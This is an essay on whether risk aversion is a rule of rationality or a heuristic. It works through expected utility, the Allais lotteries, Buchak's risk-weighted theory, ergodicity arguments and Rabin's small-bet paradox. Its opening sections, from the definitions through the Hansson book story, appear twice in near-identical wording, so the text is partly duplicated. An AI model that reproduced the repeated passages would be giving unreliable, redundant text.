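# Risk aversion, curiosity and information: is a preference for safety a rule of rationality or a rule of thumb?

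## What risk aversion is, and what would make it a norm or a heuristic

Risk aversion is, roughly, a preference for a safe option over an uncertain one that is just as good on average, or better. Most people consider it good sense, and economists routinely include it in their models of how people choose. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational. Some think rationality requires it or at least allows it, some think it is a mistake, and some think it is a habit that usually serves people well.

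A forager who has walked further into the forest than usual finds trees bearing a yellow-red fruit he has never seen before. He can eat the roots he knows, or he can eat one fruit and find out by tomorrow whether it makes him ill. The story is adapted from *Is risk aversion really irrational?* (kilobug, 2012), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality. On one view the forager should leave the fruit alone, both because it might be poisonous and because, if he ate it, he would have to make every decision until tomorrow without knowing whether he was about to be sick. On the opposing view, learning whether a whole grove is edible is worth a day of stomach ache, and he may simply be curious.

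To say anything exact about this choice one needs a few definitions. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. The formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it for a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

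EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the core claim of expected utility theory is that rational agents choose the option for which this sum is largest.

The standard definition of risk aversion concerns amounts of some good. According to *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017), a person is risk averse about money if she prefers having any amount for sure to any real gamble that pays the same amount on average. For example, she would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100.

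Expected utility theory explains her preference by the shape of her utility function. If u(x) = √x, then $100 has utility 10 and $0 has utility 0, so the coin flip has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. A sure $50 has utility √50, or about 7.1, so she prefers it to the flip. A sure $25 has utility 5, so she is indifferent between it and the flip. This amount is the flip's certainty equivalent. The difference between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent, here $50 − $25 = $25, is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most she would give up to avoid the risk. She prefers the sure $50 because her utility function is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. The first $50 adds about 7.1 to her utility and the next $50 adds only about 2.9, so losing the flip would lower her utility from that of a sure $50 by more than winning would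 raise it.

How much caution a concave utility curve produces depends on the agent's wealth. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) related the risk premium to a notion of risk aversion that decreases as wealth grows. The square-root curve has this property. If the same woman already owns $10,000, the flip leaves her with either $10,000 or $10,100, and her certainty equivalent for it rises to about $49.94. With the same utility function, she would now give up about six cents of expected value to avoid the risk, compared with $25 when she had nothing.

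### Three things that go by one name

The concave curve describes which gambles a person will accept, whatever her reasons, so it isn't quite a picture of someone who dislikes risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, measured utility by these choices. Give the best outcome A utility 1 and the worst outcome C utility 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then B has utility 3/4. B's utility therefore already reflects whatever makes her reluctant to gamble. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the assumptions behind this construction, contrasts it with a utility function that only ranks sure things. Only the order of those numbers matters, and squaring them all would change nothing, so one could not infer an attitude to risk from their spacing.

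Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by Bengt Hansson that shows what this method of measurement can miss. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of, and someone offers him an even chance of ending up with three copies or none. He refuses, and a decision analyst concludes that he must be risk averse. The gambler replies that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk and just has no use for a second and third copy. Somebody else might value each of the three copies equally and refuse because he hates gambling. Both men make the same choice, so the theory gives them the same concave curve. Some economists accept this because they only want the curve to represent choices. But the reason for a refusal matters to anyone asking whether it is rational, and I don't see how they could even ask that using a theory that doesn't distinguish between the reasons.

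## What risk aversion is, and what would make it a norm or a heuristic

Risk aversion is, roughly, a preference for a safe option over an uncertain one that is at least as good on average. Most people consider it part of good sense, and economists routinely include it in their models of how people choose. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational. Some think rationality requires it or at least allows it, some think it is a mistake, and some think it is a habit that usually serves people well.

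A forager walks further into the forest than usual and finds trees bearing a yellow-red fruit he has never seen before. He can leave it alone and eat the roots he knows, or he can eat one fruit and find out by tomorrow whether it makes him ill. The example is adapted from *Is risk aversion really irrational?* (kilobug, 2012), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality. On one view, he should leave the fruit alone, both because it might be poisonous and because, if he eats it, he must make every decision until tomorrow without knowing whether he is about to be sick. On the opposing view, learning whether a whole grove is edible is worth a day of stomach ache, and he may simply want to know.

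To say anything exact about this choice one needs a few definitions. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. The formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives it for a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is

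EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the core claim of expected utility theory is that rational agents choose the option for which this sum is largest.

The standard definition of risk aversion concerns amounts of some good. A person is risk averse about money, for example, if she always prefers a sure amount to a gamble that pays the same amount on average (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017, *What Is Risk Aversion?*). She would rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100.

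Expected utility theory explains her preference by the shape of her utility function. Suppose u(x) = √x, so that $100 has utility 10 and $0 has utility 0. The coin flip then has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5, while a sure $50 has utility √50, or about 7.1. She would be indifferent between the flip and a sure $25, since √25 = 5, so $25 is the flip's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, or $50 − $25 = $25, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes as the most she would give up to be rid of the risk. She prefers the sure $50 because her utility function is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. The first $50 adds about 7.1 to her utility and the next $50 adds only about 2.9, so compared with a sure $50, she stands to lose more utility from the flip than she stands to gain.

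How much caution a concave utility curve produces depends on the agent's wealth. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related the risk premium to a notion of risk aversion that decreases as wealth grows. The square-root curve has this property. If the same woman already owns $10,000, the flip leaves her with either $10,000 or $10,100, and her certainty equivalent for it rises to about $49.94. Her utility function has not changed, but she would now pay only about six cents to avoid the risk, compared with $25 when she had nothing.

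### Three things that go by one name

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, measured utility by the gambles a person will accept. Suppose the best outcome, A, has utility 1 and the worst, C, has utility 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then B has utility 3/4. That number already reflects whatever makes her reluctant to gamble, so a concave curve drawn from such numbers isn't quite a picture of someone who dislikes risk. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on one of the assumptions behind this construction, contrasts it with a utility function that only ranks sure things. The numbers in such a ranking show only the order, so their spacing can't reveal an attitude to risk.

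Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story by Bengt Hansson that shows how this way of measuring can hide why someone refuses a gamble. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that he must be risk averse. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he has trained himself to be neutral about risk and just has no use for a second and third copy. Someone else might want all three copies equally and refuse because he hates gambling. Since both men make the same choice, the theory gives them the same concave curve. This is acceptable to theorists who only want the curve to represent choices, but it is a problem for anyone asking whether a refusal is rational, because the answer may depend on the reason for it.

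In 2013 kilobug returned to the subject with *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*. In the comments, benelliott separated three things that people may mean by risk aversion. Three people who all choose a sure $45 over the coin flip between $0 and $100 illustrate the differences.

- Mara has no savings, and the square-root curve describes her. The $45 has utility 6.7 for her and the flip has 5. She has diminishing returns in money, which is risk aversion in goods.
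- Jonas wants every dollar as much as the last, but he dislikes having gambled and takes 10 off the value of any future in which he did. The flip gives him −10 or 90, an average of 40, so he takes the 45. He penalises histories in which he took a risk.
- Petra also wants every dollar equally and has nothing against having gambled. She agrees that the flip is worth 50 to her and the sure thing 45, and she takes the sure thing. She is risk averse in utility itself.

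Mara, Jonas and Petra respond differently when the offer changes. Mara takes the flip if she gets $10,000 beforehand. Jonas takes it if all the sums are multiplied by ten, since 500 − 10 is more than 450. Neither change gives Petra a new reason to accept, because the flip was already better by her own reckoning.

Benelliott considers Mara's pattern extremely common and perfectly rational, at least with money (he thinks it is much less common where lives are at stake). He calls Jonas's pattern rational but weird, and suspects that people who claim it really have one of the others. A critic in the same thread answered that a taste concerning risk itself can't be so rare, since plenty of people enjoy games of chance. Benelliott calls Petra's pattern irrational. The EA Forum's *Risk aversion* calls it pure risk aversion, because every payoff is measured in terms of what the agent values. Expected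 utility theory forbids it through an assumption called the independence axiom.

The distinction between Jonas and Petra is less secure than it looks from the numbers, because Petra could say that she, too, dislikes having gambled. Another commenter in the thread held that an outcome, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, cannot include the agent's own state of knowledge or way of deciding, and warned that if agents may have preferences over all their decisions, no theorem about rationality is left. The critic found this restriction hard to accept, since people may care about the states of mind of those they love and so should be able to care about their own. A partial answer is that a penalty fixed in advance constrains later choices. Jonas's penalty of 10 commits him to gambling when the stakes are ten times higher. If Petra picks a new penalty after each choice so that it always fits,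 the penalty doesn't explain her choices.

Some behaviour looks like risk aversion but is none of these. Friedman (2008), in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't*, complains that the term sounds self-explanatory but misleads people both inside and outside economics; one would expect a risk-averse person to avoid danger. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) describes himself as risk averse in that everyday sense. He looks up the statistics before letting a child take up a sport. He would not put his head under water in a Texas lake, where brain-eating amoebae kill about one person every 1.2 years, because he would then worry for a week and a half. But an hour or two of reading may be little effort if the child will play soccer for years, and worry is an unpleasant experience like any other. Suppose he pays $10 to escape an even chance of winning or losing $1,000, purely to spare himself the worry. If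 the worry is at least as bad as losing $10, he has maximised expected utility and shown no risk aversion in the technical sense.

Pruss also proposes a way to tell worriers from people who are truly risk-averse. Worriers should mind a risk more when its result is far off, because they have longer to worry. Pruss says most people are more cautious about risks that resolve at once, so worry can't fully explain their caution. The test is a good one, but he offers no data for his claim about most people.

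### Unknown chances and late results

Unlike someone betting on a coin flip, the forager doesn't know the odds and has to wait for the result. Decision theorists usually speak of risk when the agent knows the probabilities and of uncertainty, or ambiguity, when she doesn't.

Stefánsson and Bradley separate risk aversion from ambiguity aversion with a pair of coins. The first has come up heads in exactly half of a great many tosses. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Most people are 50 per cent confident of heads on the next toss of each coin. Yet experiments on similar choices suggest that they will pay more for a bet that wins $10 if the first coin lands heads than for the same bet on the second. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. The prize and the degree of confidence are the same for both bets, so neither a concave utility function for money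 nor a dislike of spread-out payoffs explains the difference. Whether or not ambiguity aversion is a mistake, it matters here because a forager who refuses the fruit may be refusing it only because nobody can tell him the odds. You can also learn more by tossing the second coin, since after one toss you know how every later toss will land, whereas another toss of the first coin adds nothing useful to what you know.

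Delay is another separate matter. One commenter on kilobug's 2012 essay imagined thinking of buying an expensive lottery ticket, buying it, and learning the result, all within a few seconds. The buyer runs a large risk but spends almost no time in ignorance. Another commenter, steven0461, gave the opposite case. If you like soup and steak equally, you would still rather have either one for certain than let chance pick, because then you'd know whether to fetch a spoon or a knife. Both meals are equally good, so there is no risk in the ordinary sense, and the only problem is that you have to lay the table before you know which is coming. The argument that an unresolved bet makes planning harder starts from this problem. It applies to the forager, who must wait until tomorrow, but it doesn't support Petra if her coin lands straight away.

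### Norm or heuristic

A rational norm is a requirement that every rational agent must meet, whatever its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative branch of the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how an agent's preferences should fit together in any circumstances but not which desires are appropriate. This makes it hard to show that reason requires caution.

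If the claim is about risk aversion in goods, its defender has to explain what mistake a stamp collector makes if he wants the thousandth stamp exactly as much as the first. His utility is linear in stamps, so he prefers a coin flip between 0 and 100 stamps to a sure 49. Calling that irrational seems to criticize what he wants. If the claim is about risk aversion in utility, its defender needs a case where nothing else favors caution. The agent must know the odds, the result must be immediate, and the utilities must already include any worry or dislike of gambling, yet taking the option with the higher expected utility must still be a mistake. It must also be a mistake for every agent, since one rational agent who is indifferent to risk is enough to refute a universal requirement.

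A defender may claim only that reason permits a kind of risk aversion. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that people are rational if they follow her rule, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Her argument doesn't imply that everyone else must follow it.

A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives good results with little effort and fails in some identifiable cases. The evidence for a heuristic differs from the evidence for a norm because it depends on which choices the agent actually meets and how much effort it takes to think them through. Suppose someone faces a hundred choices between a safe option and a gamble, and working out the better one takes effort equivalent to losing 1 unit of utility each time. Always taking the safe option is right in eighty of the choices and loses 3 units in each of the other twenty. The rule then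 loses 60 units in total and careful calculation loses 100, so the rule is better. If each error loses 6 units instead, the rule loses 120 and she should calculate. Someone who defends caution as a heuristic therefore needs to estimate how often it goes wrong and by how much, and to explain how to recognise the bad cases. The estimate must include losses from what the agent failed to learn by never trying the gamble, which are easy to overlook because nobody sees them.

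Such a rule might be useful for more than one reason. Viliam_Bur, commenting on kilobug's essay, suggested that people who judge a gamble in isolation tend to overrate it because they overlook how it interacts with later decisions, and that some risk aversion may correct the estimate. A commenter on *Rabin's Paradox*, another LessWrong discussion, argued that people learn early that gambling ruins lives, and that "don't gamble" is a useful lesson. If they then refuse an experimenter's bet worth $5 on average, their refusal may have more to do with casinos than with the bet. A few mistakes of this kind would not stop the rule from being a good heuristic, but for it to be a norm, refusing the bet would have to be right.

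## Whether rationality requires, permits or forbids risk aversion

Most decision theorists hold that rationality permits risk aversion in goods and forbids it in utility. Their reason is that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

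Three of the axioms are relatively uncontroversial. Completeness requires that she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Most of the argument about risk concerns the fourth axiom, independence:

*If she prefers A to B, then for any lottery C and any probability p between 0 and 1, she prefers A with probability p and otherwise C to B with probability p and otherwise C.*

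The reasoning is that if C comes up, she gets the same thing whichever option she chose, so C shouldn't affect her choice.

The axioms don't restrict the shape of the utility curve for money. Someone with u(x) = √x prefers a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100, someone with u(x) = x is indifferent, and someone with u(x) = x² wouldn't sell the flip for less than about $71. All three satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't require caution about money. Buchak summarized the orthodox position on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape: "You can prefer anything you want as long as you're consistent."

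The axioms forbid risk aversion in utility, as Petra's choice illustrates. She chose a sure $45 over the flip, although she valued the $45 at 45 and the flip at 50. If those are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, with $0 at 0 and $100 at 100, then she is indifferent between $45 and a 45% chance of $100. The flip gives her a 50% chance of $100, so by taking the $45 she has in effect preferred a smaller chance of the same prize. The same reasoning extends to lotteries with many prizes, because independence lets us replace each prize with an equally good chance of the best outcome. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

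Petra could answer that $45 must have been worth more than 50 to her, since she chose it. Whether her critics can accept this depends on what they mean by utility. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak distinguishes realists, who think utility measures how strongly someone wants a thing, from constructivists, who think it is only a number worked out from that person's preferences. A realist can call Petra irrational after one choice, but a constructivist needs a set of choices that no utility function fits, such as the one Maurice Allais described in 1953.

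### The Allais lotteries

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a version in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random. The lotteries pay as follows.

| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12–100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. L1 is safe, and L2 adds a small chance of getting nothing. With L3 and L4, they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well go for the larger prize.

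No utility function fits both choices. If L1 has the higher expected utility in the first pair, then

u(1,000) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2,000) + 0.89u(1,000)

and subtracting 0.89u(1,000) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1,000) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2,000). The same subtraction for the second pair, this time of 0.89u(0), gives 0.11u(1,000) < 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2,000). The two results contradict each other. The only difference between the pairs is what tickets 12–100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same under both options. They are the C of the independence axiom, so they should make no difference.

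Not everyone chooses this way. When Buchak offered Carroll a version with prizes of $1 million and $5 million, he took the riskier option both times, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, allows the common pattern. It keeps probabilities and utilities and adds a function r, which describes how much weight the agent gives to a benefit that she has only some chance of getting. List the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The value of the lottery is then

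REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts from the worst outcome, which she is sure to equal or beat. She then adds each improvement on it, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements get less weight than their probability.

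Suppose someone values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². The four lotteries are worth the following to her.

- L1 is worth 1,000.
- L2 is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1.
- L3 is worth 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1.
- L4 is worth 0.10² × 2,000 = 20.

She prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, although L2 pays $1,090 on average. With this r, she values a lottery as if she had to draw from it twice and keep the worse result, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

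In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) applies the rule to someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected utility maximizer prefers it. The start-up is worth 3.10 to someone with r(p) = p², who takes the stable job, and 4.88 to someone with r(p) = √p, who joins the start-up.

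Buchak considers all these people rational, the adventurous as well as the cautious, so her theory doesn't support the claim that rationality requires caution. She argues that knowing how much you want various things, and how likely each option is to produce them, doesn't yet tell you whether to secure something fairly good or try for something better. You also have to decide how far a chance of doing well makes up for a risk of doing badly. Two people who both want as much money as possible and agree on all the odds might decide this differently. Expected utility theorists assume there is one right way to decide it, but she doesn't think they have shown this. *Risky business*, a paper that welcomes her theory, calls it odd that the orthodox view is so permissive about what people believe and want but so strict about their attitudes to risk.

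### Did they choose between something other than money?

One can also defend the Allais choices without giving up independence, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley does in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2026. Someone who draws ticket 1 under L2 has missed a sure $1,000 and may feel terrible about it. Under L4 she would probably have got nothing anyway. If $0 with bitter disappointment is a different outcome from plain $0, the table describes her options wrongly, and her preferences don't violate independence.

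The essay's author replies that any pattern of choice could be explained in this way, so the axiom would no longer rule anything out. He has a point if the critic may add a new feeling whenever a choice needs explaining. But disappointment is a real experience, and one can test whether it causes the Allais pattern. Another commenter suggested offering the choices on behalf of a charity, with the chooser never learning the result. Someone who still chose the Allais pattern could not be doing so to avoid disappointment. Neither this commenter nor Thornley knew of a study that had tried this. One commenter said he would still choose the same way, but added that his charity wasn't well funded and needed the first million most. Independence allows the first million to matter more than later ones, so a clean test would need a good whose last unit matters as much as its first.

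In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley propose instead that an agent can value chances themselves, as well as goods such as money and meals. She then need not value a 10% chance of $1,000 a tenth as much as $1,000 itself. She might care a great deal about raising a 99% chance of winning to 100% and hardly at all about raising a 10% chance to 11%. With such desires, she can make both Allais choices and still do what she expects to be most desirable overall.

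They object to Buchak's theory because it makes attitudes to risk entirely separate from desires, whereas it seems natural to say that a cautious person wants security. Their proposal also makes Petra's choices easier to defend, since she can include the certainty of the $45 in what she values about it. But like Jonas's fixed penalty for having gambled, this explains her behaviour only if she values a given chance consistently from one choice to the next. And neither their proposal nor Buchak's theory supports the claim that rationality requires caution, because an agent could just as well prefer to leave things to chance.

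### What goes wrong without independence

Critics of the Allais choices try to show that someone who makes them will act against her own interests. Suppose the woman with r(p) = p² owns L2. She values L1 at 1,000 and L2 at 990.1, so she pays $5 to swap. Someone then announces whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and either answer leaves her worse off than if she had kept L2. If it is, L1 will pay $1,000, and L2 now has a 10/11 chance of paying $2,000, which she values at (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653. She pays another $5 to swap back, so she holds the lottery she began with and has lost $10. If the ticket is among the other eighty-nine, she gets the same $1,000 that L2 would have paid, but has lost the $5 she spent on the first swap.

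*On The Independence Axiom* traces the general argument to Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that independence follows from two assumptions about choices made in stages. The first, dynamic consistency, is that the agent carries out the plan she made at the start. The second, called consequentialism in this context, is that at each stage she considers only what can still happen. The woman above satisfied the second assumption and broke the first. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. A resolute chooser, in Edward McClennen's term, picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. She would swap to L1, hear that the ticket is among the first eleven, and refuse to swap back.

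She loses nothing to the trader, but at that moment she would rather have L2, which someone is offering her for $5. Thornley, citing Johan Gustafsson, presents this as a dilemma. Either she acts against her present preference, which looks irrational, or she has changed her preference to match the plan and so abandoned the preferences she wanted to defend. The essay answers that she never had a separate preference at the later stage, because she cares about the whole course of events. But then she must explain why the $1,000 she would have had from tickets 12–100 still matters once she knows that none of them was drawn.

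A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would swap back, so she doesn't buy L1. She avoids the $10 loss but keeps L2, although she would have preferred to hold L1 throughout. Thornley points out that in other cases such choosers pay for something they could have kept for free. They may also prefer not to hear the announcement, even when it costs nothing.

In a review with the same title as Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed bases his objection on a principle of dominance. If you would prefer one option to another on learning that some event has happened, and would like it at least as much as the other on learning that the event hasn't happened, you should prefer it now. The Allais choices break this principle. If the ticket is among the first eleven, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4. If it isn't, the two options in each pair are equally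 good. Buchak accepts dominance only where one option is at least as good as the other for every ticket. Neither L1 nor L2 meets that condition, because L1 does better on ticket 1 and L2 does better on the next ten.

Ahmed thinks this restriction gives up too much. Suppose you prefer one raffle ticket, X, to another, Y, and you can choose between two bets on a coin toss. One gives you X on heads, the other gives you Y on heads, and both give you Z on tails. Surely you should choose the bet with X, whatever your reason for preferring it. Yet Buchak's rules allow a rational person to choose the other one.

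A similar oddity arises with sums of money. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would be indifferent between a sure $25 and a coin flip between $0 and $100. If a second coin decides which of the two she gets, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of $100, which she values at 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75. She would therefore pay up to $6.25 to stop a coin from choosing between two options she likes equally. It is hard to see what she is paying for, since she has no later plans that the coin could upset. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, find expected utility theory too restrictive but also fault the theories designed to relax it, including Buchak's. One can agree that the Allais choices are reasonable and still doubt that this rule explains why.

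### Growth over the long run

So far the dispute has been about whether rationality permits more caution than a concave utility curve produces. Another argument might seem to show that rationality requires caution. It goes back to John Kelly's work on betting in the 1950s, and the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have revived it under the name ergodicity economics. Suppose a bet multiplies your wealth by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. On average you gain 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over many rounds your wealth typically shrinks by about 5% a round.

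If many people each start with $100 and play a hundred rounds, their average wealth at the end is about $13,150. The median person has about 52 cents, and only about 14% have come out ahead. The average is high because a few people win enormous amounts. The argument is that you will live through only one series of results, so you should care about how fast your own wealth grows over time rather than about the average across everyone who plays.

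Kelly's answer is to stake only part of your wealth each time. If you stake a fraction f, a head multiplies your wealth by 1 + 0.5f and a tail by 1 − 0.4f. The typical growth rate is highest at f = 1/4, where a head and a tail together multiply your wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125. After a hundred rounds, the median bettor has about $186.

This is good advice for someone who wants her wealth to grow in the long run. The fraction that maximizes growth also maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm is one concave utility function among many. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* therefore argued that this sort of reasoning counts only against risk-neutral utility. Matt Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, adds that much of this work wrongly treats expected utility theory as applying only to static problems. One can apply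 it to the whole series of bets. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021) is more favorable to Peters. It credits him with an interesting idea about what determines the curvature of the utility function, but objects that he doesn't address the role utility functions play in economics.

The trouble with requiring growth is that an agent may want something else. A critic of *On The Independence Axiom* imagines having one dollar, wanting something that costs two, and having no way to make money except this bet. Staking everything is then reasonable, because slow growth won't buy it in time. Another critic imagines having $100,000 to bet for ten rounds and vastly more in assets that he can't stake. Losing most of the $100,000 would hardly affect him, so he has little reason to protect it. Both can accept the arithmetic about what will probably happen to the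 money they stake and still bet all of it.

The essay denies that growth-seeking is just logarithmic utility under another name. When gains and losses are added to wealth and don't compound, ergodicity economics prescribes a linear utility function, and the essay holds that this change of function violates independence. Critics reply that the logarithm is nearly linear for small sums. For large sums, the logarithm seems to be a better guide. Suppose someone with $10,000 faces an even chance of winning $6,000 or losing $5,000. The bet gains $500 on average, so it raises expected utility under the linear function, but it lowers expected utility under the logarithm, as one would expect for an agent worried about ruin.

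He also uses growth to defend ambiguity aversion, but his mathematics is wrong. If you stake a fraction f of your wealth at even money with a chance p of winning, your growth rate is p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f). He describes this as concave in p and concludes that not knowing p lowers your growth on average, but for a fixed f it is linear in p. With a stake of 20%, the growth rate is about −6.1% if p is 0.4 and +2.0% if p is 0.6. These average −2.0%, exactly the rate when p is known to be 0.5. He is right that someone who knows p can choose a better stake, but that is a reason to find out what p is.

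There is evidence that people adapt the risks they take to how their wealth changes. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) had participants gamble under different wealth dynamics, with real consequences, and updated their wealth after every trial. Participants changed their risk-taking with the dynamics in a way consistent with seeking long-run growth, so a single fixed utility curve may describe real gamblers badly. Whether someone who didn't adapt would be irrational depends on what she wanted the money for.

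### Small bets and long series

Expected utility theory permits people to be cautious about money, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed that it can't easily explain how cautious they are over small sums. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she is. Buchak reports that, if the woman's utility function is concave, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

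Since she refuses the small bet, the next $110 adds no more utility for her than the last $100 did. Her utility curve flattens as her wealth grows, so a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of the next $210, and the next. Extra dollars therefore lose value so quickly that an unlimited fortune is worth at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 times as much to her as one dollar is now. Each dollar she loses hurts at least 10% more for every $210 she has already lost, so losing $1,680 hurts her at least about 2,400 times as much as losing one dollar does now. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any amount, however large. This is a rough version of the proof, and Rabin's tighter calculation brings the loss down to $1,000.

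The result holds even if she would accept small bets when very rich. If she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Hardly anyone is this averse to risk. On Mindscape, Carroll turned down the bet of $100 against $110 and a moment later accepted an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $6 million.

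Buchak can explain both answers. With r(p) = p² and every dollar equally valuable, the first bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5 and the second is worth about 1.5 million. She takes this as evidence that people are cautious for a reason that the utility curve doesn't capture. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, conclude instead that people should stop refusing the small bets. They argue that people who judge small risks one at a time do badly by their own goals, and they don't ask anyone to feel differently about risk.

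Their main example comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered a colleague a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such flips. A hundred flips gain $5,000 on average and have about a 1 in 700 chance of losing anything. Most people don't realise how safe such a series is. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler offered undergraduates a package of 150 favourable gambles with a 1 in 300 chance of an overall loss, and 49% accepted. On average, the students estimated the chance of a loss at 1 in 4. When they saw the possible results in a picture, 90% accepted. Many of the refusals came from a mistake about the odds, so a theory of rational risk aversion doesn't need to justify them.

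People can also make inconsistent choices when they consider risks separately. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Together, the popular choices give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The opposite choices give a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% of people made them. When Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with smaller stakes and showed people the combined options, nobody picked the worse combination.

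Johanna Thoma uses long series of bets to challenge Buchak's theory in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2018). She argues that if rational agents evaluate whole courses of action over time, risk-weighted expected utility recommends roughly what ordinary expected utility does. Samuelson's bet, a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, shows why. To someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally, one flip is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so she refuses it. But a package of a hundred flips is worth about $4,155 to her, close to its average payoff of $5,000. If she turns down each flip as it comes, she loses a package she would gladly have accepted.

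A risk-averse person could insist on considering each bet by itself. But then whether she accepts a bet depends on whether it is offered alone or in a bundle, and her function r no longer describes a steady attitude to risk, as Buchak wanted it to. In the interview with Carroll, Buchak replies that long-run reasoning doesn't apply to choices people make only once, such as which job to take or whom to marry. Rabin and Bazerman would agree about some large risks, since they think it wise to insure against life-changing losses. But most risks in a life are small, and there are thousands of them, so one can't treat each as if it were the only one.

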